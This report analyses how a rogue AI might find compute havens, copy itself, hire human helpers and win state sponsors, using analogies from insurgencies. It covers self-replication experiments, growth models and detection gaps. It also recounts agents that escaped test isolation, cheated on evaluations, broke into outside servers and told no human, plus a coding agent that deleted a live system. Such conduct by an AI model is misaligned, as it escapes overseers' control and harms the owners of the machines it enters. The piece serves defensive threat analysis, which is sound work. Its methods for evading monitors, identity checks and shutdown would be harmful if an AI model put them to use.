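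## Unmonitored compute as a safe haven for a rogue AI

The Tupamaros fought in a city full of police and had no safe place to recover. A rogue AI would start in a similar position, because somebody owns, houses and powers every chip it could run on. To last, it would need chips whose owner had not noticed it or did not mind.

### Three kinds of haven

RAND's three kinds of sanctuary apply reasonably well to computers. In a voluntary haven, a state or company would knowingly host the AI. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional variant of the forecast *AI 2027*, includes a cloud provider that discovers one of its customers is a rogue AI and profits from the discovery instead of reporting it.

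An involuntary haven would consist of machines whose owners don't know what is running on them. The AI might have broken into them, rented them under a false name or run up charges on somebody else's account. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent. Such a haven is only loosely comparable to a weak neighbouring state. A weak state often knows that rebels are camped on its land but can't remove them, whereas the owner of a hijacked server could switch it off if they knew. This kind of haven depends entirely on secrecy, so it is more like the farmhouses where insurgents hid in Anbar than the Taliban's bases in Pakistan.

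The internal haven would be the developer's own data centres, which already hold the weights and have some of the best chips. Mountains and jungle protect rebels because the state is weak there, but a developer controls every machine in its data centres, so an AI could hide in them only while nobody was looking closely. That could happen, because large developers run so many tests that a person could read only a fraction of what the models do in them.

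In the wars RAND studied, insurgents did best when a host sheltered them willingly. The same may be true of a rogue AI, because a willing host could replace broken chips and warn it of a search, but there is no known case to test this against.

### Machines as recruits

For rebels, havens and recruits are separate resources. A camp in Pakistan kept Taliban fighters safe but did not create new ones, and al Qaeda in Iraq kept many of its fighters when it lost Anbar. For a rogue AI, they are nearly the same resource, because each machine that shelters it can also run more copies. Switching off a hijacked server removes both the haven and the copies running there, so defenders have no survivors to chase unless those copies had already spread to other machines.

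A rogue AI may need little hardware to run a copy of itself. One model in the experiments described below has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 54 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over seven minutes. The new copy has every skill of the original, whereas a rebel commander may need months to train a recruit. One chip can also work on several tasks at once, so there can be more active copies than chips.

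Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in early 2025 that the world's Nvidia chips matched about four million H100s, then the standard AI chip. The total has grown quickly since. A thousand H100s would have been one in 4,000 of that total, so a small rogue AI population could hide in a tiny share of the world's chips. But it would be very weak compared with its opponents. By Crawley and Tanaka's account, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in 2026.

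A drawback of identical recruits is that they may be easier to detect. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists statistical fingerprints, such as habits of language and default choices of cloud provider, among the traces that might reveal an AI agent. If a thousand copies share the same habits, a method that finds one of them could find most of the others.

### How well agents can copy themselves

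In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described "rogue replication" as a separate threat, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population if models became capable enough, but models at the time could not carry out all the steps. Some current models can carry out several of the steps in a row.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) connected a host computer to a target computer on an isolated network. They told an agent to break into the target, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Some models often refused the task. The published success rates exclude those runs, but the last column below includes them.

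| Model | Weights it copied | Successes, without refusals | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
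| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, which anybody can download. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing software, which is only part of self-replication. Alibaba's Qwen models did copy themselves. The samples are small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent success rate runs from about 22 to 47 per cent. But the rate for the Claude Opus models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and newer models are probably better still.

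The copies could also make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, with no further human input. The larger Qwen model succeeded less often as the chain grew longer, in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third.

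These tests left out many of the obstacles a rogue AI would face in getting a haven. Each target had one easily exploited weakness, no defences, and chips good enough to run the model. Most poorly protected servers on the real internet lack such chips. The agents were also following instructions, so the results measure ability, and we can infer little from them about what a model would do unprompted.

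Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question, and to the internal haven, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They put agents in a cluster of machines and told them to keep their own service available while an automatic process kept shutting copies down. The instructions did not mention self-replication. Starting more copies in the original group did not help, because the process removed those too. To succeed, an agent had to set up a separate group that the process did not touch.

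Of the 21 model variants, 18 made copies in at least some runs, but only seven ever moved to safety. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 70 per cent of the time. The rest of those that made copies kept putting them in places that were already under threat. But these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. They also already had permission to start copies, so the test measures their judgement more than their ability to break in anywhere.

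Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests each of the skills an AI needs to replicate itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were better at obtaining compute and money than at copying themselves and staying on the new machines. Models were improving at several of the skills, but only in simplified, controlled environments.

In June 2026, about seven weeks after the experiments by Air and colleagues appeared, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that agents were "not yet capable of fully autonomous replication". The two papers conflict less than they seem to, partly because Bollinger and colleagues relied on AISI's work from 2025, which predates the models that did best in the newer tests. They were also describing a harder task, in which an agent escapes its developer, finds and pays for compute, and avoids detection. Air and colleagues demonstrated the middle of that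 sequence against easy targets. The June claim was already out of date about copying, but nobody had yet shown an agent surviving unaided on machines whose owners were defending them.

### The agents that left their tests

A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, on a very difficult hacking test. They found weaknesses in shared software that let them exchange messages and reach the internet, and they looked for ways to cheat.

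According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part during the week from 7 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

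For more than two months, OpenAI's own systems had served as an internal haven. The first message dates from 12 May. A team noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the later response did not understand what was happening. Governments make a similar mistake when they take early rebel raids for banditry. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild. This was like clearing a rebel base without holding it. A security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, led to the full investigation.

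OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents therefore had a safe haven mainly because nobody had extended the monitoring to these tests.

Some of the other agents declined to join in, and a few disrupted the transfer of private data, but none told a human. Only a handful of the 1,200 even considered alerting OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In Uganda, a few villagers could end a new rebel group by informing on it. Defenders against a rogue AI may get fewer such tips, though they can sometimes read the agents' reasoning, which no army can do with rebels. That advantage may not last, since AISI's *How AI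 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The models had internet access because of a configuration error, not because they had forced their way out. Their instructions said they had no access, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. But the earliest incident dates from April, and when Anthropic contacted the victims in late July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

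Meta and AISI have each disclosed a similar event. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

None of these agents was a rogue AI in the full sense. They were trying to pass tests, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that a model had copied its weights to an outside machine. Still, they got into computers whose owners didn't notice, which is what an involuntary haven requires. A rogue AI trying to stay hidden would presumably be harder to detect than agents that crashed a server.

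### A population threshold

A thousand agents working together may manage a break-in that one agent can't. Crawley and Tanaka built this idea into a model borrowed from ecology. Some animals do so much better in groups that a small population dies out while a larger one of the same species grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

In the model, N agents make one joint attempt to get more compute in each period of length τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same period, a share μ of the agents disappears because defenders find them, accounts expire or budgets run out. The population changes at the rate

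τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

It grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. When agents work alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on N, so the size of the population makes no difference. When they share their discoveries, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls slowly as N rises:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

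N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10 per cent of the time, but the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to grow. β is only 0.035, so each doubling of the number of agents cuts the failure rate by about 2.4 per cent. The laboratory would conclude from its test that the population will shrink, but a population of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow.

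That threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling β lowers it to about 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. If stronger defence made agents disappear a quarter faster, growth would require a success rate of 25 per cent, and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 2,900. Nobody has measured β for this kind of task. OpenAI's published data on teams of agents in cybersecurity stop at 16 agents, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim to know whether any current population is near a threshold.

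The model also assumes that a success adds agents in proportion to N. This would fit a stolen password that opened an enormous cloud account. But if a typical break-in yields a fixed number of machines, say 50, a population of 1,000 gains little more from it than a population of 100 while losing ten times as many agents, so growth would level off. Another weakness is that the loss rate stays the same however large the population gets. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting it rise with N as an extension, which seems more realistic because a large population is easier to notice.

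### Growth and removal

A simpler example with invented numbers shows what happens when defenders notice the population. Let g be the share of new copies that the population adds each week, and d the share that it loses:

N next week = N × (1 + g − d)

Suppose a rogue AI starts with 10 copies and g is 30 per cent. While nobody is looking for it, d is 10 per cent, because owners wipe machines and close accounts for unrelated reasons. The population grows by 20 per cent a week and reaches 107 in the thirteenth week. Defenders then notice it, and d rises.

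| Weekly removal once noticed | Weekly change | What happens to the 107 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20% | Fewer than one is left after 21 weeks |
| 30% | 0 | The number stays at 107 |
| 25% | +5% | The number doubles about every 14 weeks |

Detecting the AI stops it only if defenders can remove copies faster than it adds them. If g is constant, a delay has a modest effect. Defenders who take another eight weeks to react face 460 copies instead of 107, and at 50 per cent removal they need 28 weeks to remove them all instead of 21. But if g rises with the number of copies, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, the same delay could decide the outcome.

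A haven makes more difference than a delay. Suppose defenders remove half the copies every week except in one data centre, which has room for 50 and where they remove only 10 per cent. Once the data centre is full, it produces a surplus of 10 copies a week, which spread to other machines. Outside, new copying replaces some of the losses, so the number of copies shrinks by 20 per cent a week. It settles at 50, where the weekly loss of 10 equals the 10 arriving from the data centre. The total therefore stays at 100 even though the defenders keep clearing machines. A rebel band that recovers across a border survives in the same way. The defenders can eliminate the AI's copies only by finding the data centre.

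### What narrows the havens

Rebels can get rifles almost anywhere, but advanced AI chips come from a very short supply chain centered on Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments control these chips somewhat as they control uranium, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding features that reveal the chips' location.

Their main concern was smuggling to terrorists and small hostile states. Tracking would also make voluntary havens rarer, since a government that wanted to shelter a rogue AI would find it harder to collect chips in secret. But it would do little about hijacked machines, because a chip can be where its owner registered it and still be running somebody else's program.

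Identity checks by cloud firms make it harder to rent machines under a false name. In earlier tests by AISI, models could find and rent suitable machines but failed completely at an identity check, which suggested that they would need human helpers to use the ordinary financial system. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways to get the money for one and failed, then opened an account with a different email provider. An AI can also get around cloud firms' checks by going to the firm with the weakest ones or by using a stolen account.

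An agent may not need its own weights if it can pay for access to a strong model over the internet. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the companies that run these models the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent, because there are few such companies. However, most of these companies are not looking for rogue AI, and an agent running an open-weight model on a hijacked machine would send them no traffic. Bollinger and colleagues rate unexpected replication across machines as hard to detect from public sources but much easier with a regulator's access to private data.

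The law has moved slowly. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. Neither was in force at the end of 2025. AI companies have also loosened some of their rules on replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it from those thresholds by 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release.

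Developers can close the internal haven without waiting for a law. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### Fast copying, dormant files and expensive chips

In the experiment that ran from Canada to India, each step took about 54 minutes. If suitable machines were unlimited and every copy made another at that pace, one copy would become 1,000 in about nine hours. No government has faced an insurgency that grew this fast, and a response that took a week would come far too late.

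But suitable machines are scarce, and each needs an expensive chip and a steady supply of power. A village can feed a few guerrillas without leaving any record, but a server running at full load day and night adds to somebody's electricity bill and interferes with the work its owner bought it for. Even a careless owner therefore has some reason to investigate.

An AI is also harder to wipe out completely than a rebel band, which is finished once it loses its last dozen fighters. An AI's weights can sit in a storage account as an ordinary-looking file that uses no processing power, so defenders who have stopped every running copy can't be sure that no such file exists. But the AI can do nothing until some program or person loads the file onto a suitable chip. A model stored for a year would also face defenders with much better AI, whereas guerrillas who hide for a year may return to face much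 the same army.

Defenders can copy their AI systems too, and they have more chips and lawful access to the machines. Even simpler automation helps. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, a public software library's security system removed a model's malicious program after about an hour, although 15 computers had already run it. These defences protect only the machines they are installed on, and many small firms will probably be slow to install them.

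The fictional *Rogue Replication Timeline* has about 100,000 rogue AIs running by November 2026. That figure looks far too high. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of the kind of escape they were studying, and the agents in the later disclosures were all running in tests by their developers or AISI. But nobody can be sure the true number is zero, because a copy in a good haven would not appear in any count.

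## Human allies and state sponsors of a rogue AI

A rogue AI can survive on a hijacked server only until the owner investigates, and on a rented server only until the payments stop. Human helpers could pay the bills, repair the machines and shield them from the authorities. These helpers might be states, criminals, firms, sympathisers, or people who don't know they are working for an AI.

A state might shelter an AI to use it against an enemy or to copy it. It could provide data centres, money and protection from other governments that want the AI shut down. Criminals and dishonest firms would provide bank accounts, false papers or server space for profit. Sympathisers might help because they think the AI is conscious or are attached to it. They could give time and storage and speak publicly in its favour, but few private citizens own the chips to run a large model. A courier or technician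 might do a paid job without knowing that it was for an AI.

| Need | What an AI might manage without willing helpers | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Use stolen or invented identities until a check fails | Firms, criminals, sympathisers |
| Money | Earn it online or steal it | States, criminals, firms, sympathisers |
| Physical work | Hire people who don't know the employer is an AI | Any of the four |
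| Hosting | Hijack machines or rent them under a false name | States and cloud firms |
| Political cover | Very little | States and, to a lesser degree, public campaigns |

Money is probably the easiest of these for a rogue AI to get without human help. Legal identity is harder. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so a human or a company has to be the legal party to any lease or contract.

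### People who act for chatbots

The best-documented campaign for an AI model concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored after users protested, and retired in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag from 6,270 accounts. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 42 per cent asked OpenAI to keep or restore access. Only 3.5 per cent asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which includes releasing the weights, a step that would put the model beyond OpenAI's control. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its accuracy.

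*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the removal and found emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and practical dependence in 13 per cent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that this attachment is a safety concern because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, so users can delay a shutdown. But these users were customers asking a company to keep selling a lawful product, so we can infer little from their numbers about how many people would hide an AI from the police.

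Some users have done more than ask for a product back. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, describes people who came to believe that they had "awakened" a character in a chatbot. They posted its writings, campaigned for AI rights and spread prompts that would produce similar characters. They also saved descriptions of the character so that it could continue on another company's model. These descriptions are text, not weights, so they do nothing until someone's model runs them. The essay gives no systematic count, so we can't tell how common this behavior is.

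In a much more dangerous case, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges in a lawsuit against Google that he came to believe its chatbot Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (Fortune, 2026). In late September 2025 he went there armed with knives, looking for a humanoid robot, and tried to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the family's claim that he was following the chatbot's commands to "liberate" it.

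These are allegations, and the chatbot reportedly reminded him several times that it was a language model doing role play. Even if they are all true, they concern one vulnerable man and a chatbot that had no workable way to escape. But they suggest that a person may take serious physical risks for an AI without payment.

### People for hire

Paying strangers may be a more reliable way to get physical work done. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 listings from the site that month. Of these, 99 (33 per cent) came through channels designed for software instead of the ordinary web page. The median pay was $25 per worker.

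People can use the same channels, so the 99 listings can't be treated as a count of independent AIs. Workers couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had posted them either, because the site labelled the poster of each one as human. Four of the 303 listings were for impersonating another person, at a median pay of $60 an hour. A rogue AI could hire someone this way to get past an identity check.

The listings drew 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, so there was no shortage of willing workers. But the posters had filled only 295 places, about 2 per cent. Mehta and Deshkumar also give a figure of 97 per cent, which they seem to have calculated by dividing the number of filled places by the number of listings.

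The market still looked small in May, when *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of the tasks, 48.5 per cent required physical action. Only 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 displayed names. Of two rival sites, one had a single listing and the other had none. RentAHuman, which has a staff of three, mentions an AI-managed laundromat among its live projects in its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, but this is the company's own claim.

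The law may not deter these workers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that a hired worker who doesn't know the purpose of a job may lack criminal intent, while the AI that planned it can't be held responsible because it isn't a legal person. An AI could divide a plan into errands so ordinary that nobody would have reason to refuse them. Such helpers are cheap, but they have no loyalty, and each is a possible witness and leaves a payment record.

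### How well AI persuades

An AI might also talk people into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared an AI with 18 professional fundraisers. Both tried, in text conversations, to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

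The effect had disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave people another chance to donate. In separate conversations about politics, the AI at first moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but after five to ten months only 1.9 points remained. An AI that needed someone to keep a secret for years would probably have to stay in regular contact with them, which would create more evidence for investigators.

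*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of conversations about real petitions on 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect was mostly among people who already supported the cause. A rogue AI would therefore probably have more success asking sympathisers to act than asking people who did not already support it.

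Participants in both studies were paid, and they gave up almost nothing by signing a petition or giving away a few pence. Neither study tested whether an AI can persuade someone to commit a crime on its behalf. Asking is also risky for the AI, because anyone who refuses can report the request.

### What a state would gain and risk

No state is known to have sheltered a rogue AI, so we can only reason from how states treat rebels. Rebels usually give up some independence in return for weapons, money or shelter. With an AI, the bargain would be more one-sided, because the state could copy the AI.

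Once a government has a rogue AI's weights, it can run its own copy, retrain it and switch off the original, whereas no sponsor can duplicate a guerrilla commander. An AI that moved into a state's data centre would in practice give the state its weights and so lose most of its bargaining power. It could keep the weights to itself by working for the state from machines elsewhere, but then it would get no shelter.

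Foreign states have tended to support moderately strong rebels, and the same may be true of a rogue AI. A weak AI would offer a government little that it couldn't get from a model anybody can download, while a very powerful one might be too dangerous to host. The most likely sponsor is perhaps a state whose own models are well behind the rogue AI, or one that wants to carry out cyberattacks it can plausibly deny.

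The sponsor might also lose control of the AI. Militants in Kashmir kept fighting when Pakistan wanted calm, but Pakistan at least knew about it. An AI with access to its sponsor's networks might copy itself elsewhere without the sponsor noticing.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people could use AI to seize power, argues that plotters would be less likely to use an AI whose goals obviously conflicted with theirs. If the AI hid its goals, however, the coup might succeed and the AI might then take power from the plotters. A government could likewise sponsor a rogue AI that it believed was obedient. This seems more likely than an open alliance, since a government that knew it was hosting a rogue AI would have good reason to keep only a copy it could control.

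A sponsor could also abandon the AI under foreign pressure, or once the sponsor's own models had caught up. The AI might lose all its copies at once if they were all in the sponsor's data centres, but be little affected if it had already spread elsewhere.

### Sponsors in the scenarios

Several writers have imagined how this might go. Their stories are scenarios, so the numbers in them are guesses and not data.

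In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 70 per cent of rogue AIs in late 2026 earn money, mostly for the people who launched them. Another 20 per cent work on cyberwarfare and start with resources from states, which like them partly because their attacks are hard to trace. The cyberwarfare share rises to 25 per cent in early 2027, after China steals Agent-2, an advanced American model, and both China and the United States send out more agents.

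The sponsors then lose control of the model. Agent-2 rents machines from a dishonest cloud provider, where somebody extracts its weights and sells access to them. Other people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights. Within a month, anybody with enough compute can run the model. Many countries later make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, but some welcome the extra labour. A movement for AI rights attracts a few million human activists.

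Allies matter less in some other scenarios. A fictional AI called Clippy raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme and takes control of a billion devices with hardly any human help. Another, U3, gives itself to spies and later manipulates criminal groups and cults into working for it. The *Timeline* also suggests that a much stronger model, Agent-4, would probably lie low if it broke out, because an open challenge might provoke governments into shutting down AI chips worldwide.

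These plots differ mainly because they assume different levels of AI ability. The more an AI can do alone, the fewer allies it needs. The dishonest cloud provider is perhaps the most useful idea in them, since the provider needs no motive beyond ordinary greed and would give a rogue AI a sponsor that no treaty between governments covers.

### Denying an AI its sponsors

The Greek communists lost their main haven when Yugoslavia closed its border in 1949. Governments could try to agree in advance that none of them will shelter a rogue AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

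Such a channel could help in a crisis. If agents that had escaped from an American company attacked Chinese networks, China might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help both sides find the machines involved.

But a state that warned its rival would also reveal that valuable weights were loose, and each side might hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control. A promise not to shelter an AI would also be hard to verify, because a state could delete the AI in front of inspectors and keep a copy, which it can't do with a captured guerrilla it hands over. The channel also covers only two countries, so a third could still host the AI.

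Denying an AI hired helpers may be easier. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after studying those same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules are also designed to catch fraud and similar abuse, and would miss a harmless-looking errand.

### Who might report a rogue AI

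A cloud firm might notice unusual traffic, a bank might notice odd payments, and users might see strange behaviour in a conversation. Bollinger and colleagues rate conversations that users have shared publicly among the most useful signals and the easiest to collect. They note that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used shared conversations to document hundreds of incidents of concerning behaviour, such as deception.

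AI companies can also inform the authorities. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had alerted police to a chat in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office in Florida, and that deputies arrested her. Anthropic could report the chat only because it ran through the company's own systems.

Many potential informers wouldn't realise they were seeing a rogue AI. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. People noticed because a service stopped working. A rogue AI that paid its bills and broke nothing would attract much less attention. Bollinger and colleagues also found that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful.

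The evidence may also be scattered. A bank sees the payments and a cloud firm sees the traffic, and neither may find its own part suspicious. Bollinger and colleagues say that no institution currently combines this information to look for rogue AI. They recommend formal data-sharing between infrastructure companies and independent monitors.

Some informers would have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a cloud firm makes $100,000 a month from a customer it suspects is a rogue AI, and has a 5 per cent chance each month of being caught if it says nothing. A fine outweighs the profit only if

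fine > monthly profit / monthly chance of being caught

which here means more than $2 million. A reward for reporting would lower that figure, and so would the firm's fear that the AI might attack its systems. Embarrassment could also keep a developer silent, particularly if the AI had escaped from its own data centre.

Other AI systems could watch for a rogue one, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests that they may not report it unless developers train them to. Copies of the same model may also make the same choice, so a thousand agents could all stay silent for the same reason, whereas a thousand people would each decide separately whether to talk.

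Human helpers are less uniform, which makes a large group of them dangerous to the AI. If each helper had an independent 1 per cent chance of informing each month, five helpers would keep the secret for a year about 55 per cent of the time, and fifty would keep it about 0.2 per cent of the time. People who don't know who they are working for can reveal less, but they have less reason to stay silent if the police ask.

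### Power, chips and repairs

Unlike a rebel band, a rogue AI doesn't need villagers to feed it or join it, so its popularity might not matter. The history of insurgencies partly supports this, since rebels' supplies have mattered more than civilians' sympathy when rebels had one without the other.

But an AI still depends on people to run power stations, replace failed parts in data centres and make new chips. If they all stopped working, the AI would stop too, some parts of it sooner than others.

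However, the workers the AI depends on need not sympathise with it or even know that it exists. An electricity company supplies a data centre regardless of what is running there. Unless the workers know which machines the AI is using, they can cut it off only by cutting off everyone. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments can't remove all the rogue AIs without closing most data centres, which they consider too expensive.

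A player in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* described a similar problem. The players took months to shut down the world's servers, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. This was a game, so it shows only that informed people found the outcome believable.

The different kinds of dependence also take effect at different speeds. Cutting the power stops a machine at once, while a lack of spare parts disables machines gradually. If 5 per cent of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years, although a broken cooling system could stop a whole building much sooner. A lack of new chips would mainly limit the AI's growth. A small AI in hiding could therefore survive long without technicians, but it could hardly gather the resources to challenge a state.

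Dependence on workers would also give the AI a reason for restraint. If it badly damaged the economy or killed many people, it could lose the power supply and factories it relied on.

### What robots would change

Forethought observes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Advanced AI and robots could remove that limit for a human ruler or a rogue AI. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

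An AI with robots that could replace a failed server would no longer need its technicians, but it would still depend on people for electricity and new parts. To be independent, it would need robots that could also run power stations, make chips and build more robots. Chip factories depend on so many specialised suppliers that they would probably be among the last places where machines could replace everyone.

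Robots would create new risks for a rogue AI. A warehouse of them is much harder to hide than a file of model weights, and somebody has to make, deliver and charge them. The AI might avoid some of these risks by hijacking robots that companies or armies already use. Ordinary automation could therefore weaken human control even if nobody set out to help a rogue AI. For example, if a power company replaced its night shift with robots to save money, nobody would be on site to disconnect an AI that broke into the control system.
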